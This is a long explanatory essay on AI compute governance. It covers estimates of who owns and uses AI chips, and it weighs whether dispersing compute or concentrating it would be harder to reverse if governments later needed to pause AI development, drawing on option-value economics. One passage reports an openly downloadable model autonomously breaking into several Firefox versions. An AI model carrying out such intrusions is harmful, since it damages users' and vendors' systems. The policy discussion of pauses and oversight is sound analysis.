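# Is spreading AI compute harder to undo than concentrating it?

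## AI compute, who holds it, and what a pause would require

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and most of it now comes from specialized chips in data centers. Some people who work on AI policy want those chips to stay in few hands for now. They argue that if governments ever had to halt AI development, nobody could recover widely scattered chips, whereas the holders of a concentrated stock can give others access later. Others reply that a concentrated stock gives its holders the means to keep it, so concentration may be just as hard to undo.

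### Chips, clusters and the two jobs they do

An AI chip is a processor designed for the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, while Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and Trainium. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

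Developers of frontier systems, the most capable at a given time, need tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips, which they link into clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. In practice, operators usually put a cluster in one large data center, because communication between distant chips reduces efficiency.

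Clusters are used for training and inference, and the same chips can do either. In training, a model learns from data, and a large training run can occupy a cluster for weeks. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, but a popular service runs many copies at once. OpenAI, which has around a billion users, divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce released models.

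An AI developer does not need to own chips. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google build data centers and rent out time on the hardware inside. Customers send programs and data over the network, while the chips stay in the cloud company's data center.

Chips differ greatly in power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on chips' specifications on paper, and it misses improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a sense of how much those improvements can matter. In one year,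 the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

### Who owns the chips

The largest data-center owners are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100 chips, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

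That leaves roughly a quarter of the total for everyone else. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, probably hold the most of it. There are dozens of them, and CoreWeave is the biggest. The rest belongs to businesses that buy chips for their own use, scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Governments outside the United States have backed "sovereign AI" projects, which accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes, however, that companies rather than states appear to own most of that hardware.

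The remaining quarter of some 20 million H100e is about 5 million, as much as Google's whole fleet, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who holds it. Ownership is concentrated at the top, but the amount held outside the largest owners is already large in absolute terms.

### Who uses them

The companies that build the best-known models mostly run them on hardware they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of hardware, but they have to share it with other divisions. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 were as follows.

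| Developer | Compute in use (H100e, median) | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, some rented |
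| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The share of the world's compute this represents depends on how many chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and allows for installation time. If the lag was three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used about 38% of them. If it was six months, 12 million were running and the developers used about half.

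A great deal of AI compute is used for work other than frontier AI, such as ranking posts and advertisements, running smaller or openly published models, and research in fields like biology. Many chips could therefore keep doing legitimate work during a pause on frontier training. The pause would still have to account for those chips, because their owners might later use them for a frontier training run.

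The tenants' share of compute is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, they double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% within five. This extrapolates a short trend, and Epoch AI doubts that the industry could sustain such growth without a much larger economy. Anthropic has kept up the pace so far. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

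### How far to trust the figures

No public register of AI chips exists, so all of these numbers are estimates. For Nvidia chips, which make up most of the total, Epoch AI starts with what the company tells investors about its largest customers, uses analysts' estimates to divide those sales among individual buyers, and checks the result against the buyers' capital spending. Most of the sales estimates have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, ignore retirements, and count hardware on delivery, which can be weeks or months before it is switched on. In its newsletter, Epoch AI described the main finding more loosely, as a rise from around 60% to about two-thirds. A handful of companies clearly own most of the world's AI compute, but it is much less certain that their share rose by eight points in under two years.

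The trend may also have reversed since then. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reported that hyperscalers still supplied slightly over half of its data-center revenue but other customers had led the growth. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, planned to start selling them to outside buyers such as Anthropic, which would turn some of the large tenants into owners.

A more recent count covers sites instead of owners. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported Epoch AI's July 2026 tally of more than 60 very large data centers, running or under construction, with a capacity of about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of deployed compute. Epoch AI's list of large sites is incomplete, and some of those it omits are surely large too, so the other 73% is not all in small buildings. The figure gives a rough idea of how much of the world's compute the best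 public map of large sites does not yet cover.

### Four ways for compute to be spread

People who argue about whether compute is "spread out" may be talking about where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them, or who can switch them off. Suppose a company owns one data center with 100,000 chips and rents it to a thousand customers. The chips have one location, one owner, and a thousand users. The owner can cut off any or all of the customers in an afternoon, and so can a government with authority over the owner or the site. Each customer can stop only its own programs.

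Now suppose each of the thousand customers buys 100 chips and installs them in its own building. There are as many users as before, and each has the same amount of compute. But there are now a thousand sites and a thousand owners, and nobody can stop them all without visiting each site or persuading each owner. A call for "wider access to compute" could mean either arrangement, but this one would make a future pause much harder.

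The location, owner and user of real data centers can also vary independently. Colossus 1 is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 300,000 H100e, which xAI built for its own models. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, a direct competitor, which changed the user but not the location or owner. A single American hyperscaler may run data centers in many countries, and either the company or the host government could independently shut down a given site.

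AI compute is most strikingly concentrated by location. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to customs and production data reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. China's share looks larger in these figures than in the ownership figures partly because the latter exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, which would raise China's share of ownership from 5% to roughly 8%.

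The ability to switch chips off matters most to the dispute over reversibility. Compute is concentrated in this sense when a few owners or governments can control its operation, even if many customers rent it. It is dispersed when many independent owners hold it at many sites, so that no small group could turn most of it off. Epoch AI uses ownership as a proxy for this control, so it credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the tenant. That is a sensible approximation, but it leaves out governments. Nearly three-quarters of the world's compute is in the United States, which gives the US government potential control that a table of corporate owners doesn't show. By this standard, compute is fairly concentrated today, and the policy choice is whether to keep it that way.

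### Why compute can be governed, and what a pause needs

The idea that governments could steer AI through its hardware took its standard form in the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, whose authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a dozen or so other institutions. They started from a contrast. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold, while chips are physical objects. They then named four properties that make compute a good point of intervention:

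- **Detectability.** Large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, usually in a large building.
- **Excludability.** An owner or a government can physically keep someone from using a chip.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can measure computing power, and companies can report it in figures that others can verify.
- **Supply chain concentration.** A small number of firms dominate several key steps of production, so there are few places to apply a rule.

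Of the four, supply chain concentration helps least with a later recall, because a rule at the factory doesn't affect chips already in private hands. Detectability also has limits. Despite export controls designed to stop chip smuggling into China, the estimate of how much has been smuggled ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Sastry and colleagues also listed the centralisation of power among the risks of their own proposal to govern compute, and advised governments to leave small-scale hardware alone.

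A pause, meaning an enforced halt or limit on training more capable systems, depends above all on whether enforcers can detect violations. A government can end a training run by ordering the owner to stop or by cutting the power, but only at a site it knows about, and a single large hidden cluster could let its owner pull ahead while everyone else stood still. Enforcers therefore need to know where every cluster above some size is (proposals differ on the threshold). They also need some idea of what each one is doing, because a training run and a busy chatbot can use the same machines. Frontier training is easier to detect because of its scale. Inference, which means running a trained model, is harder to detect once the model has escaped its developer's control. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it on a small set of chips that draws little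 power and looks like any other server room. A government also cannot simply ban all inference, since that would shut down services that a billion people use. Even small amounts of inference can do damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

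## The two arguments, premise by premise

A pause on AI development would depend on knowing where the chips are, which is far easier while a few companies hold most of them. People who want to keep compute concentrated for that reason argue roughly as follows:

1. Governments may later need to pause AI development or supervise it closely.
2. To do either, they would have to locate and supervise most of the world's AI chips.
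3. Once chips have spread to many independent owners, nobody could gather them back in time.
4. Governments or owners can open up concentrated chips later, by giving more people access to them or ownership of them.
5. So, while nobody knows whether a pause will be necessary, governments should not let chips disperse.

Someone can accept this argument without thinking a pause is likely. If governments keep chips concentrated and a pause turns out to be unnecessary, they can still open compute up, but once they let chips spread, they can't reverse that if they need a pause. Economists would say that concentration has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

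The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that concentration does little harm while it lasts. A researcher who can't get chips this year loses something even if everyone can have them in ten years. If such losses were large enough, avoiding them might be worth giving up the option to pause.

### Barnett's case for preserving the option

Several proposals assume that governments could enforce a pause through chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for instance, describes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above agreed safety thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that governments shouldn't wait to pause later, because researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous, and in the meantime more hardware will spread and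 become harder to track.

The fullest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit whose governance researchers favor an eventual worldwide halt. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He wants major governments to remain able to impose sufficient restrictions if they come to believe that further frontier development poses unacceptable risks.

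Barnett assumes a ban on training runs above a certain amount of compute. Enforcing it would require moving every cluster above some size into monitored data centers, checking that nobody used the chips there for banned training, and tracking new chips from the factory onward. Enforcement would also require restricting research that could undermine the ban, such as work on training methods that need less compute, and letting rival states verify all of this. People could still use existing AI models.

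The plan focuses on training because, by Barnett's figures, a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models also take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model.

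He identifies fifteen pathways by which they could lose that ability, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult | Almost impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | Subversion of chip monitoring | Inability to track existing chips; inability to track new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and heavier use of inference |
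| Dangerous models | | | Developing them; releasing them; releasing autonomous ones |
| Political feasibility | AI company influence; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence and enforcement | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | |

Everything in the last column is knowledge or software, which people can copy. The spread of chips gets only the middle rating, "difficult", which is weaker than the premise that nobody could recover the chips in time. Barnett's text is less definite than his table, where this one rating covers two situations. He writes that widespread proliferation of hardware "might be effectively irreversible", but that chips in hidden facilities would be easier to recover, given enough political support.

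He gives several reasons for it. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow. Some states may refuse to cooperate. Diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might deal with a few of them, but that would not be enough if the uncooperative states held a lot of hardware. Governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and they may not want inspectors in their military data centers. Even a government that has honestly tracked all its chips would have to convince its rivals that it isn't hiding any.

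Barnett also points out that supervising most chips may not be enough, because a small untracked share could still support a large training run. About 5 million H100e are held outside the five hyperscalers. If governments lost track of 2% of that compute and someone managed to use it as a single cluster, the cluster would have 100,000 H100e, roughly the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. The same percentage becomes more dangerous as the world's stock grows.

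He discusses AI companies in much less detail. He expects their political and economic power to grow. Their leaders believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain from it personally, so he thinks they will lobby against restraint, perhaps with help from their own persuasive AI systems. He cites a report that one AI company had apparently funded an AI-generated news site focused on discrediting critics. Yet he rates company influence "reversible" without giving a reason, and everything he says about it explains why it would increase.

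One possible reason is that lobbying power depends on laws and public opinion, which a frightening accident could change quickly. Barnett says something similar about enforcement, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably also be willing to act against violators. But his table also includes a grid of how the pathways affect one another, which casts doubt on the rating. In the grid, company influence and society's dependence on AI each make the other's effects worse. He rates dependence "difficult" to reverse, so it's not obvious why company influence should be easy to reverse.

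That rating matters for the premise that compute can be opened up later, because the companies with the influence include those that own the chips. All fifteen pathways end with governments unable to restrain AI. Barnett doesn't similarly list ways to lose the ability to open up compute. He recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and promoting cloud access instead. This would preserve broad access for as long as the chips' owners, and the governments with authority over them, chose to provide it.

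He also warns that hardware proliferation may become irreversible without a clear signal. Nobody knows how much would be too much, so he advises governments to act early instead of waiting for one. Critics of concentration could make the same argument for acting early against concentrated power.

### The counter-argument

Their reply can be put in the same form:

1. Control of concentrated compute gives its holders economic and political power.
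2. The holders can use that power to block attempts to open compute up.
3. So nobody can rely on being able to open it up later.
4. So uncertainty about whether a pause will be necessary is not, by itself, a reason to prefer concentration.

The holders could be companies, a government, or both together, and they might entrench themselves, for example by lobbying or by making others depend on their services. The reply holds if opening up would be about as hard as recalling dispersed chips, even if it wouldn't be impossible, because the two mistakes would then be about equally hard to undo. But someone can accept the reply and still believe that governments may need a pause and that dispersed chips would make one impossible. That person has to decide which of two irreversible mistakes would be worse.

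Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator, made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), though he was objecting to licenses for frontier models rather than to the ownership of chips. He argued that people with full access to a powerful model have a huge advantage over those who can use it only through a restricted service, and that the gap widens because those with full access can also use the model to build better ones. People who crave power then try to get into the organizations that have access. Howard warned that the effects of such rules "may turn out to be impossible to undo", and urged policymakers to keep their options open. Barnett gives the same reason for the opposite policy.

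Howard also thought that limits on training compute were unenforceable, because people could pool their gaming hardware over the internet. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of permanent control, since the people who impose the limits wouldn't have much of a monopoly if anyone could get around them. Howard answered that large companies, governments and criminals would get hold of full models, while everyone else would have only the restricted service.

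*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by a blogger who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, applies the argument to the controls themselves. Whoever ran a strict worldwide regime for compute would have great power, because the controls would be severe and the resource is so important, and might use that power to make their rule permanent. The blogger rejects the comparison between chips and uranium that supporters of strict controls often make. Inspectors can check that uranium goes only to power stations without watching anyone who uses the electricity, but AI chips are general-purpose, so inspectors would have to look at what their users are doing. The blogger spent months looking for a technical way to block only the most dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.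 The blogger still supports some export controls and rules requiring sellers to identify their customers.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider an extreme case of concentration, in which Western countries merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A merger would pool compute as well as staff. They find that it would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. A single project might be easier to protect from theft, but it would also attract more serious attacks. They are more confident that it would concentrate power, because there would be no rival projects with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, less commercial pressure to sell the best systems to outsiders, and closer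 ties to the US government.

A single project could have safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, or forbidding the project to lobby. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such safeguards would last, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company with rivals keeps selling because its customers would otherwise go elsewhere, whereas a monopoly sells only while the rules require it and may become powerful enough to ignore them. The same doubt applies to any promise to open up compute later that depends on the goodwill of those who hold the chips.

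Today, however, compute is concentrated among several competing owners rather than in a single project. OpenAI, for example, rents from several cloud companies, so it could turn to another if one refused to serve it. Hadshar and Davidson's argument is therefore stronger against putting all large clusters under one authority than against the present concentration. A strict pause would move the world some way toward that single authority.

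They conclude that centralization is "probably net bad", but stress that they are very uncertain. They say they could be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if governments failed to regulate the race between several projects, or if someone designed safeguards that would hold. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and acknowledge that a higher figure could reverse their conclusion. They think how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

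Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes a more direct case for spreading access to compute. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he objects that a handful of companies now decide who may work at the frontier and on what. He cites an Anthropic policy that could quietly degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. The reversal also shows that outside pressure can still influence a company that holds concentrated AI, at least when the company gives up little by changing course.

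Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons, an institution that would have public and philanthropic money, frontier-scale compute, and researchers from many universities and companies. He admits that it couldn't match the budgets of the largest private labs. Its compute would probably sit in one or a few large data centers, so a government could find and stop the commons about as easily as a hyperscaler's site. The proposal would add an independent owner without spreading chips across many sites, so someone who accepted every premise of Barnett's argument could still support it.

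The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that restriction would achieve much. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that openly available models trail the frontier by only a few months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict those models too, then perhaps access to commercial ones, and the result would look like a permanent expansion of its powers. They consider export controls on chips modest by comparison. But they also describe US restrictions on encryption software, which were not permanent because courts and the executive branch eventually rolled them back.

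Their alternative is resilience, meaning that society should prepare to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Their earlier essay for the institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends that governments cautiously promote competition and wide availability of AI. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they also want policymakers to be ready to change course. That may be reasonable advice for models and regulations. If it involved spreading the chips themselves, it would work only if governments could get them back, which advocates of concentration deny.

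### What advocates of restraint concede

Some people who want governments to be able to halt AI acknowledge the danger of concentrated power. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. They concede that it "would pose some risk of being abused for authoritarian ends", but say that careful design and enforcement by many countries could reduce the risk.

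They compare four possible futures by the risk of "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate that risk as medium for their preferred path, an Off Switch followed by a halt, although they rate its risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low. They rate the lock-in risk as high for a US government project racing to dominate AI, and as medium for light regulation much like today's. These ratings are their own judgments, but they imply that restraint would leave the danger of permanent authoritarian rule about where it is now.

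Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, is more worried. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he supports "building the brakes" but names the concentration of power as his most salient concern about using them. He points out that a regulator doesn't have to own what it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and a national AI regulator could approve or forbid training runs while competing companies kept their chips and models.

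This separation is harder to maintain between rival countries. An international body would need to see a new American system's most sensitive technical details to judge whether it was safe, and the United States would expect any Chinese staff to pass them on. Carlsmith thinks this creates pressure toward a single shared project or a single dominant power that polices everyone else, both of which he fears. He adds that unrestrained development could also concentrate power, and that a slower pace might give societies time to strengthen their checks on power.

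### Factual premises and value judgments

Most of the premises are factual claims about the future. We can use evidence to estimate how many chips a government would have to supervise, how many it could miss without the pause failing, and how quickly it could recover chips that had spread. We can also use it to judge whether controlling compute brings political power, and whether those who hold that power could stop others from opening up access to compute, which determines whether opening up remains possible.

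The premise that governments may need a pause is partly a factual claim about how dangerous AI will become and partly a value judgment about how much danger would justify a halt. That judgment depends on what people think is worth protecting and what they would give up for it. Carlsmith, for instance, favors accepting several years of delay under ideal conditions partly because he gives a lot of weight to future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction.

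Whether governments should keep chips concentrated is also a value judgment, because it requires weighing the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of permanent authoritarian rule. Barnett and Scher regard human extinction as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. The blogger who objects to draconian measures thinks a permanent dictatorship could plausibly be worse than having no future. The two sides disagree partly about probabilities, but they also give the outcomes different weight, so they could agree on every probability and still choose differently.

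Kapoor and Narayanan raise another question of value by arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who accepts that principle and thinks the case for a future pause rests on such beliefs would object to restricting who may own chips, even if the government could lift the restriction a year later.

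## What reversibility means and how to value it

Each side says the other's policy would be harder to undo, but "undo" can mean several things, and changing the law may not change who controls the chips. Ordering every AI chip in the country into monitored buildings undoes very little if most owners ignore the order, and giving universities a legal right to buy chips doesn't widen access much if none of them can afford any.

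Economists often measure reversibility by price. Baley and Blanco (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility*, trace irreversibility to the gap between the purchase price of a company's equipment and its resale price. Buying a $40,000 van that can be resold for $38,000 is nearly reversible, whereas digging a tunnel is not. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* reduces the degree of reversibility to a single parameter. A single parameter works for a van, which its owner can sell within a week without anyone's permission. It works less well for chips and political power, because an attempt to reverse a policy can fail even when someone is willing to pay for it.

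### Five questions about reversal

A choice is reversible to the extent that people can later undo it. We can judge this by asking how much reversal would cost, how long it would take, who could do it, how fully it would restore the earlier state, and whether it would still be possible when someone wanted it.

| Question | Recalling dispersed chips | Opening up concentrated compute |
|---|---|---|
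| Cost | Searches, compensation for owners, lost services | Subsidies or new data centers, compensation for owners, less efficient use of chips |
| Time | Governments must finish before someone completes a dangerous training run | Reformers must finish before the holders can block them |
| Who can do it | The governments of all countries with a significant number of chips | The owners, or governments with authority over them |
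| Completeness | Governments may recover the chips, but not the models people trained on them and published | Newcomers may get chips, but the old holders may keep their lead and influence |
| Still possible when wanted | Depends on finding the chips and making their owners comply | Depends on whether the holders can resist |

The answers can conflict. A cloud company could give university researchers free use of 10,000 chips tomorrow at a modest cost, but only the company could decide to do it, and it could withdraw the offer a week later. If a court made the company sell half its data centers to independent firms, the change would take years and cost far more, but the company would find it much harder to reverse. Barnett rates each pathway with a single word, which can't show these differences.

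Completeness also matters more for recall than for opening up. A pause can fail because governments missed a few percent of the chips. Opening up can do some good even if it is incomplete, since researchers are better off with a tenth of the world's compute than with none. It is less clear whether a tenth would be enough to limit the power of those who held the rest.

### Chips nobody can find and a company nobody dares to touch

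Suppose the law allows a government to seize any unregistered cluster, but smugglers have brought 100,000 chips into the country without leaving records. Carrying the chips out of a building would cost little, but officials don't know which buildings to visit, so the dispersal is irreversible for now.

Informers then lead the police to 90,000 of the chips. The recall is now 90% complete, but by Barnett's figures the remaining 10,000 could still be enough to train a frontier model if one group controls them all. Perhaps the police could find those too within three years. Whether that makes them recoverable depends on when the government needs a pause. Three years is soon enough if it needs one in five years, but too late if it needs one next month.

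Suppose one company owns most of a country's compute. Competition law allows the government to break the company up, and everyone knows where its data centers are. But the army, the hospitals and the tax office all run on the company's systems. Ministers fear that if they ordered a breakup, services would fail or the company would fund their opponents' campaigns, so none of them signs the order.

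This monopoly is irreversible in practice if fear of the company is all that stops the ministers from signing the order, because they want a reversal and can't get one. If they have instead looked at the evidence and concluded that the company serves the public well, the monopoly is reversible and the government prefers to leave it alone. One way to tell these situations apart is to ask what the ministers would do if the company had no means of punishing them.

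That test fails if the company has changed what the ministers want, for instance by supplying most of the advice they receive about AI. They may then sincerely see no reason to act. In that case, it is better to ask what the people who first allowed the concentration would have wanted. If they had promised to break up any company that cut off its critics, but their successors saw a company do this and felt no need to respond, the company's influence would be one plausible explanation.

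A government can have the legal power to break up a company or to seize chips and still be unable to use it. If the power to break up a company proves that concentration is reversible, then the power to seize chips proves that dispersal is reversible too.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

The idea that a reversible choice has extra value comes from environmental economics. Two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and one by Claude Henry, examine whether to develop land when development is permanent and its future benefits are uncertain. They show that someone who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest.

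Suppose a government can preserve a valley or let a company build on it. Building will be worth 10 in the long run. Preservation will be worth either 14 or 4, with equal chances, and the government will find out which in a few years. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so a government that had to decide today would build. By waiting, it can preserve the valley if preservation proves to be worth 14, and build if not. It then gets 14 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 12. The option to decide later is therefore worth 2, the difference between 12 and the 10 it would get by building today.

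*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a general formula for option value, which is the average of the best outcomes available after learning, minus the best average outcome available without learning. Option value can't be negative, because someone who learns nothing useful can still make the choice they would have made anyway.

But a positive option value doesn't prove that waiting is right. Fisher's decision rule also includes what each choice yields in the first period, before anyone has learned anything. If building now would bring 3 more than preservation over those first few years, the government should build, because by waiting it would give up 3 to keep an option worth 2.

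Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year on it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 10%, where $1.10 next year is worth $1 today, building now yields an average profit of $300. A company that waits a year will build only if the price goes up. Waiting therefore gives it an even chance of making an $850 profit next year, and that chance is worth about $386 today. So the company should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

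Fisher showed that the two kinds of option value are mathematically equivalent in simple two-period models. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates them more carefully. The Arrow and Fisher measure is the value of learning if the valley stays preserved, whereas the Dixit and Pindyck measure is the net value of preserving it. In the valley example with an early gain of 3 from building, learning is worth 2 but preservation is a net loss of 1. Similarly, showing that governments would learn a lot while chips stayed concentrated establishes that the learning is valuable, but not that its value outweighs the losses from concentration in the meantime.

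Option value also depends on being able to learn more before deciding. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the opportunity to gather new information as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Governments would gain nothing by waiting until 2030 to decide if they would know no more about the dangers of AI then than they know today, or if the first clear evidence of danger were the catastrophe itself.

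Information is useful to a government only if it can act on it. Suppose preservation attracts a conservation movement strong enough to block building later. If preservation turns out to be worth 14, the government still keeps the valley. If it turns out to be worth 4, the government tries to build and may fail. If it is certain to fail, preserving first is worth 9 on average, less than the 10 from building at once. For preserving first to be as good as building, the government needs at least a one-in-three chance of overcoming the opposition, even if it gives up nothing by preserving the valley in the early years. The case for concentrated compute similarly depends on a real chance of opening it up later.

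### When learning favors the less flexible choice

Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that expecting to learn more doesn't always favor flexibility. The paper compares people who start with the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. If the first decision is all-or-nothing and one of the choices is permanent, expecting to learn more does make the permanent choice less attractive.

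The same can be true of choices that come in degrees. Epstein imagines a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways. The planner can pave more later but can't turn a highway back into a farm. A planner who expects better information about the future value of farms and highways never paves more at the start than one who doesn't, and often paves less.

His example of a saver gives a different result. A person divides their wealth among three periods and can't recover what they spend early. Before the second decision, they learn something about how well their investments will do. They might save more at the start so that they have more to invest once they know this. Or they might save less, because they expect to invest more wisely later and so have less reason to worry about the future. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike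 gambles that are large in proportion to their wealth. If it is below 1, better information leads the person to save more. If it is exactly 1, information doesn't change how much they save, and if it is above 1, they save less and so keep less in reserve.

Epstein finds a similar ambiguity for a company that must order machines before it knows what its product will sell for, but can hire workers after learning more. If workers can easily replace machines, expecting better information leads the company to order fewer machines and keep its choices open. If they can't, it may order more.

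Paving farmland affects the planner's future only by limiting what they can do with the land, while spending savings also leaves the saver poorer in every later situation. Spreading chips is more like spending savings. It would limit what governments could do later, but it would also change the world they had to deal with, by creating new companies, new research and new ways to misuse AI. So a government that expects good warning of danger might let some chips spread now, rather than keep more of them concentrated, because it expects to respond well later.

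Flexibility is still a reasonable rule of thumb despite Epstein's result. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper, found that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognized, though it fails when people are unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The all-or-nothing result is still useful, because a government may face an all-or-nothing choice if there is some number of dispersed chips beyond which a pause can't work. But governments decide in small steps how many chips to let go, through export licenses and individual sales, and nobody knows what that number is.

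### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

In the valley example, at least until the conservation movement appears, only one choice is permanent. Climate policy is a closer match for the dispute over compute, because both action and delay are hard to undo. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so a country that emits too much can't easily correct its mistake. A country that builds expensive equipment to cut emissions can't get its money back if the damage turns out to be smaller than it feared. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes how uncertainty gives people a reason to emit less today, in case the damage is permanent, and a reason to invest less in pollution control, in case the investment is wasted.

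*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, working paper 1998, journal article 2000) describes an earlier model by Kolstad in which pollution is permanent and people learn over time how harmful it is. If they can recover all the costs of cutting emissions, faster learning leads them to pollute less at the start. If they can't recover some of those costs, faster learning could either raise or lower initial pollution.

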